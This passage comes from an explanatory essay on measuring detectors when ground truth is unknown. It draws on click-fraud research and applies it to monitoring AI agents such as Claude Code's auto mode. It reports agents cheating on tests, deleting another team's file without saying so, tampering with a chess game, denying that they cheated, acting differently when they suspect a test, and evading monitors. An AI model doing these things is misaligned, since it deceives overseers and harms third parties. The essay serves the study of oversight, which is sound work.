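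Anthropic has since studied a similar problem in its programming agent, Claude Code, which used to ask the user's permission before most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

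The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Permission requests also differ from alarms because the agent asks about ordinary commands as well as suspicious ones. Still, the testers' situation resembles the worst case of the problem Axelsson described, with dozens of harmless requests for every dangerous one.

People also silence warnings that bother them. Security teams write exceptions into their detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these accumulate and persist. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking them first. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A monitor that raises too many false alarms may therefore check much less than its designers intended.

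### Cheap checks first in AI systems

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. The system passes prompts that the probe scores very low, flags those it scores very high, and sends the rest to the language model. The probe needs little extra computation because it reads internal numbers that Gemini computes anyway. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The work informed a monitor that Google has deployed for Gemini. It screens users' requests, so it would miss an agent that misbehaves after an innocent request.

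The researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose the thresholds, because real attacks are so rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so a security professional would trigger false alarms about ten times as often as other programmers.

Claude Code's "auto mode" checks the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that low-risk actions such as reading a file skip the check. For the rest, a language model quickly decides whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it makes the final decision.

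On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Some increase is hard to avoid with this design, because the slower check can clear actions that the quick check flagged but cannot catch any that it let through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

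The 0.4% applies to single actions, and a session may contain many. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general calculation. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.4% per check, the chance is about 10% after 26 checks and 33% after 100.

This makes some success stories hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. It may be, but mistaken blocks alone could produce the same figure if a typical session had 26 checked actions.

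Anthropic sends most false alarms back to the agent instead of to a person. The agent receives the reason its action was blocked and usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The base-rate problem remains, but a false alarm now usually leads to a retry instead of taking ten minutes of a reviewer's time. This would work less well for a monitor meant to catch dishonest users, because someone must eventually decide whether to close an account.

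Anthropic has also used a version of Google's feedback loop. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote attacks that got past the monitor and shared some of them. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it on attacks it had not shared. The monitor caught about half of the unshared attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

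### Whether the second check is independent

The calculation for two monitors assumed that their mistakes were unrelated, but monitors that use similar models may well flag the same good sessions. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would get 2,000 good sessions along with the 94 bad ones, and precision would be under 5%.

Anthropic's two checks use the same model and the same prompt except for the final instruction. The slower check has time to reason, and that was enough to clear about 95% of the quick check's false alarms, so two checks don't need different models to be useful. We can't tell from this how independent the checks are, because the slower one ran only on actions the quick one had flagged.

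Shared blind spots do the most damage when one layer is supposed to catch what another missed. Google's alerts were useful partly because they used information that the filters didn't have. Anthropic's study with paid testers gives little evidence that human reviewers complement a language model in the same way. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers refused 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

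A monitor that resembles the agent may also be misled by the agent's justifications for its actions. Anthropic therefore gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's messages. It also withholds the results of those actions, such as the text of a web page, because they might contain a prompt injection. The monitor did worse on tests of overeager behaviour when Anthropic included all this material.

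This doesn't remove the similarity between the models. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" proposed changes to a program, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code. Presumably the agent interprets the request too broadly, and then the monitor does the same. A fixed limit that the payment system enforces, such as the shop's $50 cap on refunds, is a better safeguard against this kind of error.

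### When normal behaviour changes

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why anomaly detection did well in network security research but companies rarely used it. They argued that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common and mostly harmless. An operator still has to work out whether each unusual event is an attack, and mistakes can do serious harm. Researchers also lacked good data for testing their systems. Sommer and Paxson advised them to look for specific threats instead of anything out of the ordinary.

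Most of this applies to AI agents. An agent may solve a problem in a way no earlier agent has tried, and a customer may be paying for that. Sudden changes in behaviour are also a bigger problem with agents than in advertising. People's clicking habits change, and Tuzhilin noted that a large change could leave Google's filters out of date, but people don't all change on the same day. A new model can alter the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. If the old model took 40 actions on a typical task and the new one takes 200, a monitor that flags unusually long sessions will flag nearly everything.

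Thresholds can fail even when the model stays the same. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests for agents. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20% on a separate group of tasks. For the main monitor, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 0.2% of the time. The agent ran on a small model, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial systems.

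Gao also gives a formula for how many good examples it takes to set a threshold safely. Suppose a provider collects *m* good sessions and sets the alarm to go off only above the highest score among them. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most *F*, it needs

*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

For a false alarm rate of 5%, 59 good sessions are enough. The provider with 10 million sessions needs a rate of roughly 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 good sessions. If it took 300,000 ordinary sessions instead, about three would be bad, and one of them might have the highest score and set the threshold too high. Someone would therefore have to review at least the highest-scoring sessions by hand. The guarantee also holds only while future good sessions resemble the sample, so the provider may have to repeat the work for every new model.

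Providers have one advantage here over ad networks, which can't observe next year's clicking habits in advance. A provider can run a new model on thousands of familiar tasks before releasing it and adjust the monitor to the results. These tests will still miss whatever users do with the new model that they never tried with the old one.

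## Testing a detector when the true answers are unknown

Calculating a detector's recall requires knowing how many bad events it missed. We could calculate a recall of 80% for the hypothetical monitor that caught 80 of 100 bad sessions only because the example gave the total. In practice, a company knows which events its detector flagged, but the bad events it missed are unlabeled and mixed in with the good events it let through.

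The company lacks ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which events were good or bad. Google had to defend its click filters without it.

### Google's indirect evidence

Tuzhilin wanted to score Google's filters by the usual measures, such as valid clicks wrongly discarded and invalid clicks missed, but Google had no way to calculate them. Its engineers thought it would be extremely difficult to label even a sample of clicks systematically and without bias. Tuzhilin disagreed, but accepted that they had more urgent work.

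Google offered indirect evidence instead. Its filters overlapped, and the older ones had missed only 2% to 3% of the clicks that a new filter caught. The slower offline checks also found few invalid clicks compared with the filters, although Tuzhilin pointed out that these checks might be bad at finding them.

Some of the evidence about Google's filters came from refunds. Advertisers' complaints had risen drastically since late 2004, but the number of refunds had barely changed. This could mean that the filters had improved, that Google had become less willing to grant refunds, or that press coverage had made advertisers nervous. Tuzhilin ruled out the second explanation after watching the investigators at work. He thought the third was quite likely, but expected that so many extra complaints would have led to at least a few more refunds if the filters were poor. This argument depends on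 advertisers noticing fraud. The accounting firm would notice if seventeen clicks used up its budget early in the morning, but probably not if a botnet added one click a day.

Google also compared conversions per advertising dollar. Its partner sites attracted far more invalid clicks than its own search page, yet advertisers got nearly as many conversions per dollar on the partner sites. This is probably the best evidence, because the filters don't decide what counts as a sale. It isn't conclusive, though, because conversions per dollar would also look normal if half the clicks on a site were fake but clicks there cost half as much.

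Tuzhilin accepted all this, but said that as a scientist he was used to much stronger evidence. He also warned that Google had so many advertisers that a ruinous attack on one of them would not show up in the overall statistics.

### What an overlap can show

The 2% to 3% figure sounds impressive because of a simple piece of reasoning. Suppose detector A flags 800 bad events and detector B flags 500, and 400 events appear on both lists. A has caught 400 of B's 500, or 80%. If B's 500 are a fair sample of all bad events, A catches 80% of everything, so its 800 catches imply a total of 1,000:

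estimated total = (A's catches × B's catches) / overlap = (800 × 500) / 400 = 1,000.

The detectors have flagged 900 different events between them, so about 100 went undetected by both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second.

If there are another 1,000 bad events that neither detector can recognise, A still flags 800, B still flags 500, and the overlap is still 400, so the estimate is still 1,000. But the true total is now 2,000, and A's recall is 40% instead of 80%. Running both detectors for another year wouldn't reveal the mistake.

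Even if no group of events is completely invisible to the detectors, the estimate will be too low if the same events are easy for both detectors to catch. False alarms usually make it too high. If 100 of B's flags were false alarms that A didn't share, B would have only 400 real catches, and the estimate should have been 800.

On this reasoning, Google's existing filters had a recall of 97% to 98%. But the same team had built both the old and new filters and had already tried the obvious ideas. The figure may be right for the kinds of click that the new filter could detect, but it doesn't measure recall for other kinds.

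The estimate is more useful if the two detectors rely on different evidence. A shop whose agent pays refunds could compare a monitor that reads transcripts with an accountant who checks refunds against returned parcels. A plausible excuse in a transcript wouldn't affect the accountant's check. Both would still miss an agent that gave customers bad advice without paying them anything.

### Google's 2007 figures and the disputed losses

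In 2007, Google reported that invalid clicks had stayed below 10% of all clicks in every quarter since 2002, and that clicks it found to be invalid only after an advertiser complained made up less than 0.02% of all clicks. Out of a million clicks, Google would therefore have discarded fewer than 100,000 on its own and refunded fewer than 200 after complaints.

Neither figure is a rate of fraud. The 10% included the second click of every double-click and many doubtful cases, and provable attempts at fraud were a small minority. A single attack could also raise it. In Google's example, an advertiser with a daily budget of $10 receives $1 million worth of fake clicks. If the filters discard them all, the advertiser loses nothing, but the invalid click rate for the whole network goes up. The 0.02% counts only clicks that an advertiser noticed and Google then agreed were invalid, so it is only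 a lower bound on what the filters missed.

Other people's estimates were often higher. *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* (Haddadi, 2010) reported that most academics and consultants thought 10% to 15% of pay-per-click advertising was inauthentic. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) cited around 30% of clicks.

Estimates in dollars vary even more. The Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, and the security company White Ops, now called HUMAN, put worldwide losses to bots at $7.2 billion for 2016 and $6.5 billion for 2017. Both figures come from the same series of studies, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Dave, Guha and Zhang, in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (2012), gave a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only for clicks and for an earlier year.

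People disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose an ad network receives 1,000 clicks, of which 90 are fake, and discards 80 of the fakes. Fakes then make up 9% of all clicks but only about 1% of the clicks that advertisers pay for (10 of 920). Someone selling fraud protection will prefer to quote the 9% figure, while an ad network will prefer the 1%.

Estimates of ad fraud differ partly because the true amount is unknown. Dave and colleagues explained that ad networks don't know how many fake clicks they miss, so they tend to underestimate fraud. The networks accuse outside analytics firms of overestimating it, and nobody can check because the firms keep their methods secret.

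### Sending a detector events of a known kind

A tester who can't find out the truth about existing events can run a planted test, which uses new events. The tester knows the correct classification of each new event because they created it.

The crudest way to test a detector is to buy traffic. A company sets up its own website, orders 10,000 cheap visits from a seller and counts how many its detector flags. Real readers cost much more to attract, so most of the visits are probably automated. But the seller may mix in some real people, for example by opening the page behind another one they are reading, so the company can't be sure which visits were automated.

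Testers who generate the clicks themselves know which ones are fake. Dave's dissertation, *Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks*, describes trying twenty known patterns of fake clicks on live ad networks, and no network caught them all. In *Click Spam Prevention Model for On-line Advertisement*, Zingirian and Benini (2018) ran a very small test by sending clicks to their own ad, and in one example Google discarded about half. A few dozen clicks are too few to measure precisely what share a detector catches, but even one missed fake click proves that it has a gap.

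### Ads that nobody should want to click

Dave and colleagues found a way to attract other people's fake clicks and know that they were fake. They ran 216 ads on ten ad networks, aimed at people interested in a celebrity, yoga or lawnmowers. Half were ordinary ads, and half were controls with the same targeting and budget but with five random English words as their text. Hardly anyone would click on such a control ad out of interest, but many programs that generate clicks do so regardless of the text.

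The control ads attracted about 30,000 clicks and cost the researchers about $1,000. On the well-known networks, the researchers investigated 26% of the control clicks and judged all of them fraudulent. The networks had discounted only 6% to 20% of the control clicks, so even the best network had charged for some that the researchers judged fraudulent. If nearly all the control clicks were bad, as the researchers assumed, the networks' recall on them was 6% to 20%.

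These figures don't include a false-positive rate, because a control ad attracts almost no good clicks that a network could wrongly discard. A network that never charged for a click would therefore get a perfect score.

The researchers also wanted to know what share of clicks on an ordinary ad was fake. They sent some visitors straight to the advertiser's page and others through an extra page, where they had to wait five seconds or click a link. People who wanted to see the advertiser's page were more likely to make the effort. The researchers then counted "gold-standard" visitors, who stayed at least five seconds and, on a computer, moved the mouse.

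Suppose 300 clicks on the accounting firm's ad get through the extra page. The nonsense ad, shown equally often, sends 100 clicks through the same page, so about 200 of the 300 are genuine. If 20 of those 200 come from gold-standard visitors, the rate is 10%. On the direct route, the firm gets 1,000 clicks and 60 gold-standard visitors. If these are also 10% of the genuine clicks, 600 clicks are genuine and the other 400, or 40%, are fake.

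In the researchers' notation, the genuine share of direct clicks is

*P* = *g*<sub>d</sub>(*l* − *l*′*d*/*d*′) / (*n*<sub>d</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>).

Here *g*<sub>d</sub> and *g*<sub>i</sub> are the numbers of gold-standard visitors who arrive directly and through the extra page, *n*<sub>d</sub> is the number of direct clicks, and *l* and *l*′ are the numbers of clicks from the real and nonsense ads that get through the extra page. The ratio *d*/*d*′ corrects for how often the network showed each ad. The example gives 60 × 200 / (1,000 × 20), or 60%.

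This method estimates the rate of fake clicks on an ad but can't determine whether a particular click is fake. It also needs roughly 25 gold-standard visitors before the estimate stabilizes, and a small advertiser may wait a long time to get that many. For two of the three topics, the estimates were close to the discounts that Google and Microsoft's Bing already gave on search ads. The researchers took this as validation, but their reasoning is partly circular because it assumes that these two networks caught most fake clicks.

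Some results on mobile networks were clear without a formula. One network charged for more than a third of the clicks, although over 95% of its visitors left the page in under a second. On another, people or programs clicked nonsense ads about as often as real ones.

### Bluff ads

Haddadi had earlier proposed that ad networks continuously mix a few such ads into ordinary pages. Some of his "bluff ads" would show irrelevant text to the right audience, and others would show sensible text to random people. The network would not charge for them. It would compare each visitor's clicks on bluff ads with their clicks on real ones, and treat an unusually high ratio of bluff to real clicks as a sign of a bot.

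In a tiny experiment on Google's search pages, he showed young women in Britain an ad for travel in Asia and a bluff ad about internet routing. The real ad got 2 clicks from 264 views, and the bluff ad got none from 140. But even with the same click rate as the real ad, the bluff ad would have had about a 34% chance of getting no clicks. He also avoided sites where bots were likely, because he was interested in how ordinary people would react. The experiment therefore gives neither a detection rate nor a useful false-positive rate.

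*Detecting Spam Publishers By Serving Honeypot Ads* (Bogorad et al., 2019) applied the idea to publishers. If a site's visitors click on unattractive ads much more than on genuine ones, the publisher is probably using bots. This requires far fewer bluff ads per visitor because the network can combine data from all of the site's visitors.

Bluff ads take space from ads that pay, and too many of them make the network look bad at choosing relevant ads. They also work only on clickers that can't tell a relevant ad from an irrelevant one. Haddadi worried that bots might learn to tell the difference, and a language model now does so easily. An AI agent looking for running shoes would ignore an ad about internet routing, as its user would.

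### Clicktok's replayed clicks

Nagaraja and Shah built a much larger set of labelled clicks. They recorded 217 million ad clicks on a university network between 2015 and 2017 and treated these as legitimate. Then they replayed some of the clicks on isolated machines that they had infected with click-fraud software. Any extra click that left a machine must have come from the malicious software, so they labelled it fake. About 10,000 malicious programs produced fake clicks.

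Two methods have been tested for catching programs that copy a real person's clicks to look human. The "mimicry" method looks for repeated timing patterns, because real people rarely repeat the gaps between their clicks exactly. In the "bait-click" method, the ad network adds a few clicks at set intervals in the user's browser and doesn't charge for them. If the same intervals turn up again in other clicks, a program has probably copied the bait.

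These are some of the results for clicks on Google's network:

| Method | Fake clicks per device per day | Data | Recall | False positives per million good clicks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mimicry | 1–4 | 1 week | 62.8% | 660 |
| Mimicry | 1–4 | 12 weeks | 78.0% | 190 |
| Mimicry | More than 15 | 12 weeks | 99.3% | 40 |
| Bait clicks | 1–4 | 1 week | 66.4% | 510 |
| Bait clicks | 1–4 | 12 weeks | 89.3% | 40 |
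| Bait clicks | More than 15 | 12 weeks | 96.8% | 30 |

Bait helped most against slow fraud, but only with 12 weeks of data. With one week of data from Microsoft's network, it caught 51% of slow fraud, compared with 67% for mimicry. Bait did slightly worse than mimicry against heavy fraud on Google's network over 12 weeks, probably because many of the heaviest programs clicked at random times and did not use the bait.

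The labels for fake clicks are more reliable than those for legitimate ones. A campus with thousands of computers presumably had some infected machines, and their fake clicks would have been labeled "legitimate" unless the researchers filtered them out. If Clicktok correctly flagged one of these clicks, that would count as a false positive. The malicious programs also came from an existing collection, so the recall figures apply to kinds of fraud that somebody had already found.

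### What a planted test proves

If a provider plants 59 bad sessions and its monitor catches all of them, the provider can be 95% confident that recall is at least 95% for sessions like those. The calculation is the same one used to set thresholds. The result doesn't apply to bad sessions that differ from the planted ones.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted prompt injections and 30% of planted sessions in which the agent exceeds its permissions. Its overall recall is 84% if nine in ten real bad sessions are prompt injections, but 36% if only one in ten is. The tests can't show the real mixture of bad sessions or their base rate, because the tester chose how many of each kind to plant. Even 36% may be too high if real bad sessions include a kind that nobody thought to plant, as with the 1,000 events that neither detector recognised.

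Planted tests are more convincing when someone who didn't build the detector writes them, as when Apollo wrote attacks on Claude Code's monitor. They should also pass through the whole live system, including the people who review alarms, because a tired reviewer may dismiss a planted session that the monitor correctly flagged.

### Decoys for AI agents

A website owner can test agents with a honey website, which exists only to attract automated visitors and record what they do. For example, a fake shop might include instructions, invisible to people, to type a specific harmless word into a form. Any visitor that types the word has almost certainly read and obeyed the hidden text, so it is probably an agent open to prompt injection. A visitor that doesn't type it might be a person, a careful agent or a simple crawler. The test also covers only agents that visit the site, and most agents working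 for a user have no reason to go to an unknown shop.

Deployers can use decoy credentials, which are fake passwords or access keys. A shop could leave a file with a fake payroll password in a folder that its email agent can read. The password opens nothing, but an attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Opening the file shouldn't trigger the alarm, since an agent may do that while looking for something else. As with a bluff ad, there is hardly ever a good reason to use the password, so false alarms should be rare. They can still happen, for instance if an employee asks the agent to collect old passwords and test whether they work.

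A decoy's big advantage over a laboratory test is that it measures what agents do during real work. But it detects only one kind of misbehaviour. A decoy payroll password would miss an agent that overpays customers to end conversations, because that agent would never use the password.

### Tests that tempt agents to cheat

Laboratory tests can cover more kinds of misbehaviour by giving an agent a task and a dishonest way to complete it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes such a test of 20 models. The test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them.

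*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

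The gap between the top and bottom scores is too large to be luck, but smaller gaps may be. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide very different behaviour. An agent that always cheats in two of 25 scenarios and never in the rest scores 8%, the same as one that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario, but the first would be much easier to fix.

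The designers put a tempting shortcut in every run, so these numbers don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. If one ordinary session in 1,000 offered a similar shortcut, a model that took it 62.8% of the time would cheat in about 63 sessions per 100,000, and a model that took it 0.8% of the time would cheat in fewer than one. Nobody knows what share of real sessions offer such a shortcut, and it surely differs between a programmer and someone booking a hotel.

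How strongly a test tempts the model to cheat also matters. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. It could win only by cheating, and users seldom give an agent a task like that.

Instructions also change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after some warnings. Without warnings, the models succeeded in 41.5% of runs and did so honestly in 26.1%. Successes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of successful runs. Earlier audits of such exercises had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, but the denominators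 and models were different.

Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't supply the true answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

These tests can also do real damage. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online. A fake click in a planted test costs a few dollars at most, but an agent that escapes from a badly isolated test can attack a company that never agreed to take part.

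### Measuring misbehaviour in ordinary use

Public reports give some idea of what goes wrong outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe and 40.7% negligible. Nobody has verified the incidents or knows how many sessions they came from, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a slightly wrong refund. Like Google's 0.02%, the list includes only what somebody noticed and reported.

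A provider could instead pick sessions at random and have people read them. The transcripts would let them judge many of the sessions, but they may find almost no bad ones. If 1 session in 100,000 is bad, a random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A sample would need a million sessions to contain ten bad ones on average, and reading it would take about 167,000 hours at ten minutes per session.

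The provider can save time by reading most of the sessions that its monitor flags and a small random sample of the rest. But if it reads 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged sessions, finding one more or one fewer bad session changes the estimated total by about 1,000. The provider should still read the random sample, because otherwise it will never see the kinds of misbehaviour that its monitor can't detect.

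### When a model suspects a test

A test that tempts a model to misbehave measures its ordinary behaviour only if the model acts as it would in real work. It might not, because test environments often look artificial. The company may have no history, the files may all be new, and the password may be exactly where a careless agent would find it. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but cheats in 20% of the others. Its measured cheating rate will be 2%, although it cheats in 20% of the sessions it believes are real.

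A model that suspects it is being tested may look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It may look more dangerous because it takes risks when it thinks that nothing around it is real, as Claude models did when testers told them they were in a simulation. Testers can see this suspicion if the model writes it in its reasoning, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Fraudsters have a similar reason to avoid decoys. Haddadi noted that a bot could easily ignore trap ads that were invisible to people by checking whether each ad was visible. Nagaraja and Shah saw a benefit in this, since a fraudster who must separate bait from real clicks has his own detection problem to solve. That raises the cost of fraud, but it wouldn't deter a model.

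Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by starting from real sessions and changing one detail, if users' privacy allows it. They can also compare how often an easily counted behavior occurs in tests and in real work. If an agent gives refunds above its limit in 1% of test conversations and 4% of similar real ones, the tests are missing something.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested causes less trouble when the test is of the monitor instead of the agent. The tester can tell a model to misbehave or write the bad transcript by hand, because it doesn't matter whether the model would have done the same on its own. The planted session may still look artificial, and the monitor may flag it for that reason alone. To check, the tester can plant harmless sessions made in the same way. If the monitor flags many of those too, its high score on the bad ones is little evidence that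 it can detect misbehavior.

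## Finding coordinated activity that no single event reveals

Some fraud can be detected only by comparing events with each other. A single click on the accounting firm's ad may well come from someone who needs an accountant, but thousands of clicks from the same browser in a day are almost certainly fake, even though each one looks exactly like the first. Similarly, if a few thousand home computers each visit a blog once, the visits look normal. They become suspicious if the same computers also visit twenty other blogs that have nothing in common.

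### Counting repeated clicks

The easiest pattern to look for is the same visitor clicking on the same ad again. Even this is hard at scale, because the network has to compare each new click with millions of earlier ones. *Duplicate Detection in Click Streams* (Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2005) does this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of earlier clicks.

The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. When a click arrives, several formulas called hash functions each convert its identifier into a position in the row. If any of those positions still holds a 0, the click is new, and the filter sets them all to 1. If they all hold a 1 already, the click is probably a repeat. The filter never misses a repeat within the period it covers, but it sometimes flags a new click by mistake because earlier clicks have already set all of that click's positions to 1.

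The researchers tested this on 5.58 million real clicks from one day in August 2004. About 1.49 million of them, or 27%, repeated an earlier click. With ten hash functions, the filter wrongly flagged about 1 new click in 9,000. It needed roughly 7 megabytes of memory, while a full list of the identifiers would have taken about 260.

One click occurred 10,781 times and another 4,487 times, and both were judged fraudulent. Most of the other repeats are harder to interpret, because an honest person may click an ad twice in a day.

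The result also depends on what counts as the same visitor. Metwally and colleagues first used the internet address, but this flagged far too much, because hundreds or thousands of computers in an office or university can share one. They switched to the cookie, an identifier that the ad network stores in the visitor's browser. A cheat can delete the cookie after every click to look like a new visitor each time, so they watched for addresses that receive new cookies unusually fast.

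An AI provider has the same difficulty. If it counts requests by company, it may lump together the requests of a thousand employees, and if it counts by account, it will miss a user who keeps opening new accounts.

### Publishers with the same visitors

Counting repeat clicks doesn't help if each computer clicks only once or twice on each site. Suppose two dishonest publishers each control 1,000 hijacked computers, and each computer can click twice a day on a site without the ad network noticing. Working alone, each publisher gets 2,000 fake clicks a day. If they share their computers, each gets 4,000, and no computer clicks more than twice a day on either site.

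In *DETECTIVES* (2007), the same three researchers looked for these coalitions by comparing the sets of internet addresses that visited each site. They measured the similarity of two sites by dividing the number of visitors they shared by the number of distinct visitors to either site. If two sites have 1,000 visitors each and share 400, they have 1,600 distinct visitors, so their similarity is 400/1,600, or 25%.

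Honest sites had far less in common than that. The researchers analysed 54 million traffic records from the ad network Fastclick. They ignored any address that had visited ten or more sites, because many people probably shared it. Of the remaining pairs of sites, 99.98% had a similarity below 1%.

The researchers then searched for groups in which every site was similar to every other. The largest had 29 sites, 15 of which also belonged to a second group of 22. In most groups, the sites had joined the network at about the same time. This is good supporting evidence, because the similarity score did not use joining dates. In one run, Metwally and colleagues found strong evidence of fraud for more than 93% of the sites they had flagged. That figure is an estimate of precision, and nobody knows how many coalitions they missed.

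They also argued that a large group of similar sites is very unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose one in ten pairs of honest sites looked similar by mistake. Five sites form ten pairs, so the chance that five honest sites all look similar is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. But this assumes the mistakes are independent, and a single popular address can make many honest sites look alike at once. When the researchers raised the cut-off for ignoring an address from 10 sites to 40, the number of similar pairs rose from 81 to 647, and many of the resulting groups were noise.

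A coalition can also hide by sharing less. If *Q* sites take part and each lends every one of its computers to *q* of the others at random, the similarity of any two sites is

*q*(*q* + 1) / (2(*Q* − 1) + *q*(2*Q* − *q* − 3)).

If 100 sites each lend every computer they control to ten other sites, the overlap between two sites is only 5.3%, although each site now receives clicks from eleven times as many computers as it controls. The researchers' 10% threshold would have missed this coalition. They could catch it by lowering the threshold to 5%, but only because honest sites overlap so little.

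A coalition that spreads its sites over several ad networks is even harder to find, because no single network sees enough of the overlap. Metwally and colleagues expected specialised auditors to emerge whom the networks would trust with their traffic records.

### BotMiner compares two groupings

A company or university can look for botnets among its own computers in a similar way. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) starts from the fact that the computers in a botnet have to communicate with whoever controls them and carry out orders such as sending spam. If one program controls them all, they should do both in much the same way.

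BotMiner first groups computers by how they communicate with outside servers. It summarises a day of traffic between a computer and each server by the number of connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Computers with similar patterns go into the same group, even if they contact different servers.

Separately, BotMiner groups computers by what they do. It looks for four suspicious activities: scanning other computers, trying to break into them, sending spam and downloading programs. It discards any group with only one computer.

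Then it compares the two sets of groups. Suppose 80 computers scanned the same port, 100 share a communication pattern, and 72 are in both groups. Calculated as for websites, the overlap is 72/108, or 67%. Either grouping alone would produce many false alarms, because file-sharing programs communicate much as bots do and plenty of honest people download programs.

The researchers mixed recordings of eight botnets into a day of traffic from a university campus. BotMiner detected all eight, finding every infected computer in six and missing one in each of the other two. Over ten days of campus traffic without the added botnets, it wrongly flagged between 0% and about 1% of the computers each day, mostly because of program downloads.

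These results are a little less impressive than they look. The researchers created five of the botnets themselves, with four computers each. The recordings of the three real botnets lacked some or all of the malicious activity, so the researchers assumed that BotMiner would have correctly grouped those computers by their activity.

BotMiner was designed to work no matter how a botnet's operator sends commands, since operators had already changed their methods several times. But it depends on the bots acting alike, and Gu and colleagues acknowledged that an operator could randomise the communication, give each bot a different task or have each one send a single spam message a day. They thought few operators would do this, because a botnet that sends one message per computer per day isn't much use.

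### Summaries of summaries

BotMiner can't read the computers' messages. A provider of AI agents often can, but a monitor that reads sessions one at a time will still miss this kind of misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, an operation that produces fake clicks in bulk.

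When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, it wanted to detect click farms and similar misuse. A model can't read hundreds of long interactions at once, so the monitoring system works in two stages. First, a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), noting what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing, rating the possible harm and citing specific interactions. If the report looks worrying, a person reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

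Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues call the second-stage reports highly reliable but give no figures.

The worst behaviour found outside known tests was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although nobody had listed that among the harms to look for. Those attempts are more harmful than spam, so they may have come from testers. The post doesn't mention any actual click farm, so we can't tell how well the method finds them.

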